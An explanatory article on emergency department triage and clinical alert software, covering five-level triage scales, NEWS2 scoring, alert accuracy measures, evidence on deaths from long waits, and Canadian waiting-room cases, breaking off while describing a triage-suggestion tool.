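# AI alerts and triage in emergency departments: human review and the safety of long waits

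## How triage works and where software enters

An emergency department (ED), called A&E in Britain and the ER in North America, is the hospital unit for unplanned, urgent care. Patients often arrive faster than clinicians can see them, so staff sort them by how urgently they need care, a process called triage. A nurse usually does this within minutes of arrival, based on a short conversation, a look at the patient and a few measurements. The nurse gives the patient an acuity level, commonly one of five, and most patients then wait. US EDs received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023).

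Some patients get worse while they wait, and in a crowded waiting room nobody may notice. Hospitals have begun to use software to reduce this risk. Some programs suggest an acuity level when the patient arrives. Others recalculate a patient's risk as new measurements come in and send a named person or role an alert, which is a request to review the patient. Many of the newer programs use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients. Whether any of these programs makes waiting safer depends a good deal on when in the visit it acts and what is known about the patient at that point.

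### From the door to a ward bed

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with an ache across her chest and upper abdomen and some nausea. Reception staff register her first. In *Initial Assessment of Emergency Department Patients* (2017), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine told departments to register every patient within five minutes. It also told them to manage the queue at the desk, because people in it are already waiting for triage but their wait isn't recorded. Newer English guidance has since replaced that document. A self-check-in kiosk can handle part of registration by letting the patient enter her own symptoms.

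Initial assessment comes next. In NHS England's *Guidance for emergency departments*, the term covers three processes: streaming, which directs patients to a suitable service, such as the ED itself or an urgent care clinic; triage; and rapid assessment and treatment. In NHS England's *The model emergency department*, this stage takes up to 15 minutes from arrival, and rapid assessment is for high-acuity patients. For chest pain, the nurse also needs an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within 10 minutes. A tool that suggests an acuity level is used at this stage, while the nurse is deciding which level to assign.

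The woman's ECG looks normal, and she goes to the waiting room with a middle triage level. In some departments a nurse can take blood before a doctor has seen the patient, so results may come back while she is still waiting. Software can send an alert during this time if her observations change or a test result is abnormal. Eventually a clinician examines her, orders more tests and decides whether to admit her. If she is admitted but no ward bed is free, she stays in the ED, which is called boarding. She can still deteriorate during this second wait.

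### The five-level scales

In the 94% of US EDs that use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the triage nurse makes four decisions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will need. Two or more is level 3, one is level 4, and none is level 5. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, and an X-ray counts as another. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may assign a more urgent one.

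Active chest pain that suggests an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart muscle, belongs in level 2. The woman's case is less clear. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac patients may have nausea, fatigue or weakness instead of classic chest pain, and tells nurses to pay close attention to women. But her tracing is normal. If the nurse suspects a stomach problem, expects blood tests and an X-ray, and finds a heart rate of 96, a respiratory rate of 18 and a saturation of 96%, the woman belongs in level 3.

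How long a level 3 patient should wait depends on the scale. The ESI ranks patients but sets no time limits, so each department decides how long they can wait. Other scales set a maximum wait for a clinician at each level. The British Manchester Triage System has 52 flowcharts for different kinds of complaint. The nurse picks the one that fits and checks for discriminators such as danger to life, severe pain or a reduced level of consciousness. The discriminator that applies determines the patient's category. *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients* gives the time limits below, from a department that did not use the lowest category. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) has also been used outside Canada. *An Evaluation of a Modified CTAS at an Accident and Emergency Department* covers a hospital in Port of Spain, Trinidad. The Australian limits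 come from the review *Drinking from the Holy Grail* (2024).

| Level | Manchester | Canadian | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| 2 | 10 min | 15 min | 10 min |
| 3 | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 4 | 120 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 5 | 240 min | 120 min | 120 min |

The designers of the scales set these time limits mostly by reasonable expert opinion, without objective findings, as *Emergency centre triage category allocations and their associated patient flow timeframes* points out. A government can also add time limits to a scale that has none. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes how Poland did this by regulation, adding the Manchester time limits to a scheme based on the ESI.

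Departments often miss the time limits, and in one study they missed them most often for the sickest patients. In *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (2026), staff met the target for 23.8% of level 1 patients and 14.7% of level 2 patients, compared with 74% to 90% at the less urgent levels. At level 1, the average time from the end of triage to the doctor's first entry in the record was 38 minutes. The actual wait was probably shorter, because a doctor who is resuscitating a patient writes the note afterwards.

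A triage level also goes out of date. Under the ESI, the nurse assigns it at the first encounter, based on the patient's condition at that moment. If the patient gets worse before leaving the waiting area, the nurse may raise the level and should record why. Nobody should lower it, or change it at all once a physician or advanced practitioner has seen the patient. So a "3" on the screen at four o'clock may reflect the patient's condition at noon, and during boarding it gives staff very little information. Staff can update their knowledge of the patient's condition only by reassessing the patient with new observations, and they have to find time to do so. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine asked for repeat assessments in 2017, and also warned that an early judgement can anchor later ones.

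### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the illness warrants, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. The Faculty of Emergency Nursing's *Right Patient, Right Place, Right Now* (2025) describes the choice of level as "a balancing act with clinical risk on every side" because under-triaged patients can deteriorate in the waiting room, while over-triage slows the whole department. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, who wait longer behind someone who could have waited.

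Both errors are common. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses using the ESI chose the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which they were right about 43% of the time at the high-risk decision, the step that separates level 2 from the rest. In the studies it cites on abdominal pain, nurses under-triaged up to 31% of patients, and 52.1% of those over 80. Researchers in the US veterans' hospitals found that Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients. More experienced nurses tend to under-triage, while newer ones tend to over-triage. Crowding also distorts levels when colleagues press the triage nurse to assign a less urgent one because the department is full.

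Any such rate depends on what the researchers took as the right answer. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* summarises two studies of the Manchester system in children. One compared it with a reference scale and found over-triage in 54% of patients and under-triage in 12%. The other, by Roukema and colleagues, used a standard based on vital signs, resources used and hospital admission, and found 40% and 15%. A standard that includes what happened later can also count a triage decision as an error because of something no nurse could have seen at the door. If the woman with the aching chest turns out to be having a heart attack, her level 3 will count as under-triage even though the nurse followed the rules.

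### An early-warning score, added up

Triage scales sort people on arrival. An early-warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, with set actions at set totals, and staff can recalculate it whenever they take new measurements. Britain's standard version is NEWS2, from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The college recommends using it at the first hospital assessment, including in the ED, and throughout the stay. Six measurements score 0 to 3 points each, and a patient on supplemental oxygen gets 2 more. The cut-offs are in the college's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Here are the woman's scores at triage and three hours later.

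| Measurement | At triage | Points | Three hours later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 128 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 96 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.9 °C | 0 | 37.2 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **6** |

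No single value in the later set is extreme, but together they score 6, above the threshold of 5 for an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness, and repeat the observations at least hourly. At 7, the patient needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and continuous monitoring. She could reach 7 even if her saturation improved. If oxygen raised it to 97%, she would lose the one point for saturation but gain two for receiving oxygen.

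The first column matters just as much for someone who is waiting. For a total of 1, the minimum frequency for repeat observations is every four to six hours. A department that kept to this minimum would not yet have taken the second set, so no software could have calculated the total of 6.

There is some evidence from EDs that patients with higher first scores are at greater risk. The Royal College of Physicians reports audit data on 2,003 patients with sepsis (organ failure that follows an infection) from 20 UK departments. Of those who first scored 0 to 4, 5.5% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. These figures show only how well the score predicts death in one illness, not whether acting on it saved lives. The score also has its firmest official role in sepsis. According to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning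 Score (NEWS)*, England's national guideline body uses NEWS2 thresholds to grade sepsis risk and to time treatment.

NEWS2 can miss a heart attack in a patient with chest pain because it includes no ECG, blood test or measure of pain. Such a patient can have steady vital signs and score 0 or 1. The college does not recommend NEWS2 for children under 16 or in pregnancy. It provides a separate oxygen saturation scale for certain patients with chronic lung disease, whose normal readings would otherwise raise their score. It also tells staff that clinical concern always overrides a low score.

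### Measuring accuracy

Suppose software watches 100 waiting patients, of whom 10 will deteriorate in the next few hours. It sends an alert on 26 of them.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alert | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, which in this example is 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't trigger an alert, here 72 of 90, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or will have, the condition, here 8 of 26, or 31%. A nurse who answered all 26 alerts would make 18 trips to patients who were not going to deteriorate.

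Positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 20 of 1,000 patients were deteriorating, the software would send 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so fewer than 8 in 100 alerts would be right. A hospital that has only a vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity therefore also needs to know how common deterioration is among its patients to estimate how many alerts will be useful.

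All three figures depend on the threshold, the score or condition at which the software sends an alert. With a lower threshold, the software catches more patients who are sick but also sends more alerts for patients who are well. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which covers every possible threshold. It is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and caution that a good AUC does not establish that a tool beats ordinary triage at the threshold a clinic would use.

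### Four kinds of software

Software that suggests an acuity level runs at the triage desk, using the information the nurse has just entered. The simplest tools follow the flowcharts of an existing triage scale. Machine-learning tools can also use past visits from the patient's record and the nurse's free-text notes. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used such a system. Nurses valued the quick suggestions and the consistency between colleagues, but one said she could not confidently rely on the software without knowing its logic. Adoption is uneven. Mao and colleagues write that only a small number of Chinese hospitals have intelligent triage. In England, *Model ED Snapshot* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Carnall Farrar, lists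 AI-supported triage as still under exploration.

A self-check-in kiosk has less information, because the patient answers its questions before a nurse has seen her and usually before anyone has taken her pulse. She may not mention the ache if nausea bothers her more. Ashour and colleagues found that patient-facing symptom checkers, which also rely on self-report, generally favour sensitivity over specificity. They therefore tend to overestimate urgency.

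An alert on a waiting patient comes after triage and depends on new information, most often a fresh set of vital signs. Electronic records can already calculate NEWS2 and send the alert automatically, but the Royal College of Physicians insists that hospitals keep the standard scoring and thresholds when they do. Information systems also usually display the triage time targets to staff, according to *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System* (2024). Unlike these alerts, a timer that has passed 60 minutes shows only that the patient has waited an hour, not whether her condition has improved or worsened.

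An alert on a test result depends on a single finding, such as a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. It could catch a heart attack that NEWS2 misses, but only if someone has drawn the patient's blood. Someone must also receive the alert, and a patient in the waiting room may not yet have a doctor responsible for them.

A hospital using any of these tools must decide how much the software may do alone. "Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve the software's output before it affects care. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* describes an early and simple case, a computerised Manchester system. The software assigned a category from the nurse's selections, and a nurse who disagreed could choose a different one, which is called an override. A kiosk that reorders the queue before any nurse has read the answers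 has no human in the loop. Alerts are harder to classify, because a clinician decides what to do about each alert, but nobody has to review the patients for whom the software sent none. The nurses Mao and colleagues interviewed were unsure where their part ended and the software's began.

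## How long waits harm patients, and which harms an alert could prevent

If the hospital admits the woman with the aching chest, she waits first for a clinician and then for a ward bed. An alert during the first wait could get her examined sooner. During the second, known as boarding, an alert could prompt a clinician to check on her again, but it can't free a bed.

Boarding often lasts much longer than the wait for a first clinician. In a study by Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) of patients admitted from EDs to medical wards, the average patient spent 3.5 hours in the department before the decision to admit and another 6.2 hours boarding. The 3.5 hours included the examination and any tests, so the wait for a first clinician was shorter than that.

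The evidence on the two waits also differs. Researchers have measured mortality in millions of admitted patients, but most of the evidence on people who die before a doctor sees them comes from inquests, hospital reviews and press reports of single cases.

### Deaths after long stays in English departments

The best-known English figures come from a study by Jones and colleagues in the *Emergency Medicine Journal* in 2022. They linked admissions from every major ED in England from April 2016 to March 2018 to national data on deaths. They kept only each patient's first admission in that period, because people who attend repeatedly tend to do worse. That left 5,249,891 patients, of whom 433,962 died within 30 days of admission.

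Old and frail patients are more likely to die however long they wait, so a raw comparison of short and long stays would mislead. The researchers therefore used logistic regression to estimate each patient's probability of dying, based on age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses, the hour and month of arrival, and earlier emergency visits and admissions. The model also included crowding, measured by the share of patients who were exceeding the four-hour target when the patient arrived. The researchers then grouped patients by time spent in the ED, in 15-minute intervals. For each group, they added up the probabilities to get the expected number of deaths and divided the actual number of deaths by it.

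This ratio began to rise about five hours after arrival and kept rising roughly linearly up to 12 hours. The largest increase, 8%, was among patients who stayed six to eight hours. The researchers also calculated how many patients must be delayed for one extra death to occur. *JC*, a journal-club post on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, gives this number for each length of stay. The last column converts it to a rate.

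| Time in the ED before moving to a ward | Delayed patients per extra death | Extra deaths per 1,000 delayed patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 hours | 191 | 5.2 |
| 6 to 8 hours | 82 | 12.2 |
| 8 to 12 hours | 72 | 13.9 |

For comparison, about 87 in every 1,000 admitted patients died within 30 days overall.

Jones and colleagues timed the whole stay, from arrival to the move to a ward. They could not separate treatment from waiting in their data, or the wait for a doctor from boarding. They also counted only admitted patients, so their results leave out people who died in the waiting room or after the ED sent them home. A hospital therefore can't use the study to judge how dangerous its waiting room is for patients no doctor has seen.

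Howlett and colleagues measured boarding, the wait for a bed after the decision to admit, separately from other waits. They found that 56% of medical patients boarded for more than four hours, and they estimate one extra death for every 69 of these patients. At those rates, a hospital that admits 12,000 medical patients a year would have 6,720 such patients and about 97 extra deaths. Each hour of boarding was also associated with 2.15 more hours on the ward afterwards. The researchers conclude that boarding itself uses up beds, and that a hospital with 20 patients boarding could clear the backlog by admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks. This holds only if the delay causes the longer stay. Sicker patients might both board longer, because they need a particular kind of bed, and take longer to recover.

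### How the College reached 15,860 deaths

In June 2026 the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimated that 15,860 deaths in England in 2025 were associated with long waits in EDs. The notes to RCEM's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) give enough detail to repeat the calculation:

1. In 2025, 1,688,555 patients spent 12 hours or more in a major ED before staff admitted, discharged or transferred them.
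2. Of these, 1,141,944 were waiting for admission to a ward. The College leaves out the others, since the mortality study covered only admitted patients.
3. For every 72 patients who stay eight to 12 hours before admission, Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death.
4. Dividing 1,141,944 by 72 gives 15,860, or about 305 deaths a week.

RCEM's calculation takes a ratio from stays of eight to 12 hours and applies it to stays of more than 12 hours. Jones and colleagues excluded those longer stays from their mortality analysis because the recorded times were unreliable. RCEM calls its estimate conservative, and it may be, because risk may keep rising after 12 hours and the estimate leaves out deaths among patients who waited between five and 12 hours. But in the study period, only a little over 3% of admitted patients stayed more than 12 hours. Such stays are now much more common, so the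 patients who have them may be quite different, and nobody has checked whether the ratio still fits.

The College also reports that deaths have risen almost tenfold since 2015, when its estimate was 1,657. Because it calculates deaths by dividing the number of 12-hour waits by 72, this rise reflects only the increase in those waits and is not independent evidence that more people are dying.

RCEM's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England*, which draws on national data, counts almost 17 million visits to major EDs in 2025, the most ever. Staff admitted, transferred or discharged 60.5% of patients within four hours, against a standard of 95%. The report also counts 489,138 patients who waited 24 hours or more and 1,744,993 who waited at least 12 hours from arrival. The 12-hour figure is about 56,000 higher than the total in the press notes, and the report does not reconcile the two.

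Official statistics also count 12-hour waits from the decision to admit, but RCEM (2023) objected that this measure leaves out many patients who come to harm. The measure counted 554,251 patients in 2025, the highest number on record. They made up only about half of the 1,141,944 admitted patients who had been in the department for 12 hours or more, but they had all boarded for at least 12 hours on top of the time it took to assess them.

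### Whether the sickest patients wait longest

A very ill patient may stay ten hours because doctors order more scans, ask specialists for opinions and take longer over a difficult decision. She is also more likely to die, so illness rather than delay may explain some of the extra deaths in the study. Jones and colleagues adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but these don't show how sick someone was on arrival, and the data contained no pulse, blood pressure or other vital signs. Trust the Evidence's *The NHS’s Most Dangerous Waiting List Is in A&E* calls this a vital issue, and St Emlyn's also raises it.

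Trust the Evidence still concludes that long waits contribute to deaths, because the study was large, mortality rose with the length of the delay, and there are plausible ways for delay to do harm. Size is the weakest of these arguments. Five million records make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't remove a bias that affects all of them. The steady rise in mortality is also limited evidence, since it would appear if patients stayed longer the sicker they were.

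The plausible mechanisms are stronger evidence that long waits harm patients. Patients in crowded departments get painkillers and antibiotics later, and staff can't watch them closely in corridors. Older people can become delirious after many hours without daylight or sleep. Beds tend to come free late in the day, so delayed patients often reach the ward at night, when it has the fewest staff.

Missing severity data could also bias the result in the other direction. Where triage works, the sickest patients leave the ED sooner, so a study without data on how sick they were will understate the harm of waiting.

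Jones and colleagues cite a study in which economists modelled what would have happened in England between 2011 and 2013 without the four-hour target. The economists estimated that the target had cut 30-day mortality by 14%. Because they compared having a target with not having one, their estimate depends less on which patients happen to wait longest. However, a target also changes things other than waiting, such as how quickly doctors order tests.

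Chris Moulton, who co-wrote the 2022 study, accepts in Relias Media's *Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients* that cause and effect are very difficult to prove, but he sees good reasons to keep stays below five or six hours. RCEM was more confident in 2023, when it said that independent actuaries and economists had confirmed the results. Those analysts could not have answered the objection about severity unless they had patients' vital signs.

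Trust the Evidence also replies that even a quarter of the estimate, or 3,965 deaths a year, would be a major safety problem. This is a good reason for a government to act without waiting for a better number, but it assumes that bias accounts for no more than three-quarters of the estimate, and nobody has measured the bias. Long stays probably cause some deaths, but the number is much less certain than a figure like 15,860 suggests.

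A hospital considering alerts should pay more attention to why these patients wait. RCEM attributes most long waits to exit block, in which patients can't leave the ED because the wards are full. Average bed occupancy in 2025 was 93.1%, and on a typical day 12,906 patients were well enough to leave hospital but still in a bed. Alerts don't change this, but during boarding an alert could help a patient who gets worse unnoticed on a trolley, or one whose antibiotics are late. It would not prevent delirium or a midnight transfer to a thinly staffed ward. The 15,860 is therefore not an estimate of how many deaths alerts could prevent, and a vendor who presents it as one is misusing it.

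### When nobody takes a new measurement

Individual cases give details that mortality statistics lack, such as what staff knew at a given hour and how they responded. They can't show how often something happens, because journalists and coroners seldom hear about patients whose decline a nurse caught in time. The cases below are all Canadian and involve four failures: nobody takes a new measurement, nobody reads a result, staff see the danger but have no space or clinician free, and the disease does not show in the data.

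Darrell Mesheau called an ambulance just before 9 p.m. on 11 July 2022 and died after a night in the waiting room of a Fredericton hospital. Global News' *Inquest in case of Fredericton ER waiting room death begins* (2024) reports the evidence. A nurse measured his vital signs at 11 p.m. but did not enter them in the computer until four hours later. She measured them again at 2:03 a.m., found them within normal limits and shared a joke with him. At about 3:40, a colleague who had gone to fetch another patient told the nurse she was concerned about Mesheau. At 4:28 the nurse found him unresponsive, with a weak pulse. Security footage showed that nobody had physically interacted with him since 2:03.

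An alert based on an early-warning score would probably not have helped. His last recorded measurements were normal, and the 11 p.m. set was not in the system for most of the night. A reminder that his next measurements were overdue would have suited this case better, but its value depends on how often measurements are due. The hospital now requires checks every two hours for patients at his triage level, so the next set would have been due at 4:03, only 25 minutes before the nurse found him. The colleague was concerned before then. If she could have sent an alert herself, and someone had responded, he might have had a review about 45 minutes sooner.

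Someone also has to be free to respond to an alert. After 11:30 p.m., one person was both team lead and triage nurse, and 17 admitted patients were boarding in the department. An alert can change what happens in a case like this if it leads a nurse to take new measurements while the patient can still be treated. The evidence does not show whether earlier treatment would have saved Mesheau.

### When nobody reads a result

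Stacey Ross, 55, went to St. Boniface Hospital in Winnipeg with chest pain on 3 January 2026. She waited 12 hours before a physician saw her and referred her to a cardiac clinic, with an appointment on 21 January. She returned on 15 January because of her pain and waited another 12 hours, during which staff tested her blood for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

Global News' *‘Maddening’* (2026) quotes from the hospital's letter to her family about what happened next. Triage staff did not review the result, which the hospital attributed to "patient volumes and competing demands". Someone later looked at it and found that the troponin was raised. At 10 p.m. Ross told her sister that her condition had not changed since she arrived. A doctor saw her 45 minutes later, found that her condition had changed, and ordered more tests. She died within hours.

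An alert could have helped more in her case than in any of the others. The hospital had already tested her blood, and the result was available before the doctor saw her. Software would only have had to recognise an abnormal value and send it to someone who could act on it, without predicting anything. That could have brought the doctor's examination forward, although the published account does not say by how long.

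The letter's explanation also shows how such an alert could fail, since the triage staff who missed the result that busy evening might have missed a software alert too. The hospital has since arranged rapid consultations with a cardiologist in the ED, so staff have someone to call about a worrying result.

Her family believes that the failure to pass on the troponin result killed her. In September 2026, more than eight months after her death, they still had no finding from the medical examiner. An alert could have prompted someone to read the result. Whether it could have saved her life depends on what she died of and how treatable it was that evening.

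### When staff see the danger but have no space or clinician free

A man died at the Royal Alexandra Hospital in Edmonton several hours after arriving on 8 May 2026. Brian Wirzba, president of the Alberta Medical Association, told The Canadian Press that staff gave the man some initial treatment, but he went back to the waiting room because the ED had no free stretcher (CityNews, *Another man has died while waiting for care at hospital*, 2026). The province's health agency was investigating and released no details, so the public account doesn't include his illness or vital signs.

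Staff had recognised that he needed treatment and had begun it. An alert with the same information would have added nothing, because he still needed a stretcher. A later alert could have helped only if he got worse after the treatment and nobody noticed. The nurse in charge might then have moved a more stable patient off a stretcher to make room. Such a swap passes some of the risk to the patient who gives up the stretcher, and it is possible only if someone in the department is well enough to move.

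Mimi St-Georges, who was 61, went by ambulance to a hospital in Laval, Quebec, with chest pain. According to the coroner's report, as Global News describes it, staff judged her less urgent after her first ECG was normal, although the pain continued. When it got worse, staff raised her triage priority, but she stayed in the waiting room until she lost consciousness, almost three hours after she arrived. She died in a resuscitation room. The autopsy found that her aorta, the body's main artery, had torn and then ruptured.

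Staff had already raised the patient's priority, which is what an alert is meant to achieve, but she remained in the waiting room. It is unclear from the press account whether the department was full, and a lack of space may not be the whole explanation, because the coroner questioned how staff had assessed, prioritised and reassessed her. Another alert to the triage desk would have given its staff no new information. An alert to a physician, with a requirement to examine her within minutes, might have changed the outcome if a physician was free and the hospital could have operated in time.

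Doctors in Alberta say such cases are common. In January 2026 they sent the provincial government a letter describing six deaths and more than 30 near misses in two weeks, which they blamed on overcrowding. Castanet's *Alberta emergency doctors detail waiting room horrors, preventable deaths to minister* summarises several of them. In one, a man in his fifties with a fever, weakness and a rapid heart rate went home after almost eight hours in a waiting room. An ambulance brought him back hours later, and he died of a severe blood infection. Fever and a fast pulse both score points on NEWS2, so software might have flagged him before he left. Another patient had already seen emergency physicians and waited nearly 24 hours for a specialist before dying of kidney failure. Only an alert that reached the specialist could have sped up that visit. The stories are anonymous, and the government said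 it could not comment on unverified information.

UK emergency departments also lack space. RCEM cites a 2025 study, UNCORKED, in which almost one in five patients in UK EDs were in corridors or other overflow areas. At certain times, between about 10% and 26% of the departments that responded had no resuscitation cubicle free. If a correct alert arrives at such a time, staff know which patient needs a cubicle but still have to find one. Alerts can help a department decide who gets the next free space, but they can't prevent deaths caused by a complete lack of space.

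### When the disease does not show in the data

St-Georges's first hours in hospital also illustrate a different failure. A tear in the aorta can leave the ECG normal. Doctors usually need a scan to find it, and they order one only if they suspect a tear. Software that reads the ECG and vital signs may miss the tear because those measurements show no sign of it. The software can also do harm if staff take the lack of an alert to mean the patient is safe. St-Georges's warning sign was her continuing pain, which software can use only if someone asks about it again and records the answer.

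Prashant Sreekumar's case may belong here, but much about it is still unknown. Sreekumar, 44, developed severe chest pain at work on 22 December 2025. A client drove him to the Grey Nuns Community Hospital in Edmonton, where he waited nearly eight hours. In Global News' *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025), a family friend says the first assessments showed nothing abnormal but Sreekumar's blood pressure kept rising. His wife recalls that his ECG had come back and he was waiting for blood results. In India Today NE's *‘I cannot bear the pain’*, his father says his son rated the pain at 15 out of 10 and nurses checked his blood pressure from time to time. When staff called him into the treatment area, he collapsed within seconds.

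If the family's account is right, staff did take new measurements, unlike in Mesheau's case. But an early-warning score might still have missed the change. NEWS2 adds points for low blood pressure, but it adds none for high blood pressure until the systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, reaches 220, and it adds none for pain. His pressure could therefore have risen a long way without adding a point. Software with a different rule could have sent an alert, such as a rule requiring a medical review whenever severe chest pain lasts more than an hour or blood pressure rises over several readings. Many other patients would also meet such a rule, and staff would have to review them all.

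Alberta ordered a judge-led inquiry into his death, which is to examine the circumstances and publish findings and recommendations (Global News, *Alberta orders inquiry into death of man waiting for care*, 2026). In October 2026, *Man that died in Edmonton ER room needed immediate intervention* (Mulcahy, 2026) reported a surgeon's view that he had needed immediate intervention. This is one expert's opinion, not a finding of the inquiry, and it does not establish whether staff could have recognised the need from what they knew that afternoon. In November, Global News' *Alberta’s hospital triage program now in operation* reported that the inquiry would resume in December and that six EDs now had physicians helping with triage.

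An earlier review by the provincial health authority made 16 recommendations. Global News' *Recommendations made following review into Edmonton emergency room death* lists ECG technicians at all hours, permanent nursing posts to support triage and the waiting room, and a larger department. The review also looked at clinical decision support software, which includes alerts. Most of the measures in the article add staff or space, which would help whether or not the patient's measurements showed the danger.

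The inquiry has not established a cause of death or said which failure, if any, led to it. If it finds that a worrying blood result of his went unread, as Ross's did, an alert on that result might have brought a doctor to him sooner. If it finds that staff recognised the danger but had nowhere to treat him, an alert would have made little difference. If his measurements did not reveal the illness, only an alert that took account of his pain, or a doctor who examined him, could have found it in time.

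## Using software to set priority on arrival

A patient's first acuity level largely determines how long she waits, so getting that level right is one way to make waiting safer. Software that suggests a level can help only when nurses would otherwise choose the wrong one and correcting it leads to earlier care.

### How often nurses choose the wrong level

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest count of triage errors. It covers 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 northern California EDs of Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital group. By the study's definition, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated 28.9% of patients as more urgent than they were (over-triage) and 3.3% as less urgent (under-triage).

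The researchers could not re-examine five million patients, so they defined the right triage level in a way that a computer could apply to records. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments and events into four grades of seriousness. The most serious grade included ventilation, or transfer to intensive care or an operating room, within an hour of arrival. The computer then compared each patient's care with the level the nurse had assigned. It counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if she had any treatment or event in the two most serious grades, and as over-triaged if she used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians checked 200 records by hand and agreed with its classifications 96% of the time.

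This definition depends on what happened after triage, so a level 3 patient with diabetes counts as under-triaged if her blood sugar was normal on arrival but fell during the wait and she needed concentrated glucose. Such cases may be common, because concentrated glucose was the drug that most often led to a level 3 visit being classed as under-triaged. It accounted for 11,984 visits, and more than half of those patients took insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. The researchers accept that their method can't fully account for patients who got worse after triage. For some of the 3.3%, then, the nurse could not have chosen a better level on arrival, and only a second check would have helped.

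Judging triage in hindsight also inflates the over-triage rate. A nurse who gives level 2 to a patient with a sudden, severe headache is following the rules, but if the patient needs only a scan, the computer records an error. Sax and colleagues also counted what they call meaningful errors, such as a level 3 patient who should have been level 1 or 2, or a level 2 patient who used no resources at all. By this stricter definition, nurses under-triaged about 1.1% of patients and over-triaged about 7%.

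Those percentages are small partly because most patients aren't critically ill. Among patients who received care in the two most serious grades, nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9%. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but had been assigned level 4. Under-triage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others, and Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged, after adjustment for other differences. All the hospitals used version 4 of the ESI. Version 5 came out in 2023 with clearer instructions for levels 1 and 2, so current error rates may differ.

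A wrong triage level does harm mainly by delaying care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same hospitals, measured the delay for 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a type of heart attack that shows on an ECG. The table gives the adjusted time from arrival until a clinician ordered a test or drug.

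| Condition | Order | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Head scan | 12.8 min | 15.2 min |
| Bleeding around the brain | Blood-pressure drug | 85.0 min | 118.3 min |
| Torn aorta | Chest scan | 37.2 min | 46.1 min |
| Torn aorta | Beta-blocker | 30.7 min | 48.3 min |

Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta also stayed in the ED about an hour longer before definitive care. For heart attacks, the difference in time to an ECG was less than a minute. Nurses in these departments quickly order an ECG for anyone with suspicious symptoms, whatever their triage level, typically within five minutes of arrival.

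The heart attack comparison is flawed because the researchers counted patients as under-triaged if they reached the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, within an hour without having been assigned level 1. Some of these patients were therefore among those whom staff treated fastest. Even so, a hospital should check its standing rules before it buys software. If every patient with chest pain already gets an ECG within five minutes, a more accurate triage level has less room to improve care for heart attacks than for a torn aorta.

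### From the complaint to a suggested level

TriageGO is a machine-learning tool that suggests an ESI level while the nurse is still at the triage desk. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works:

1. The software collects the patient's age, sex, main complaint, current medical problems and way of arriving, such as by ambulance. It also takes five vital signs: heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure.
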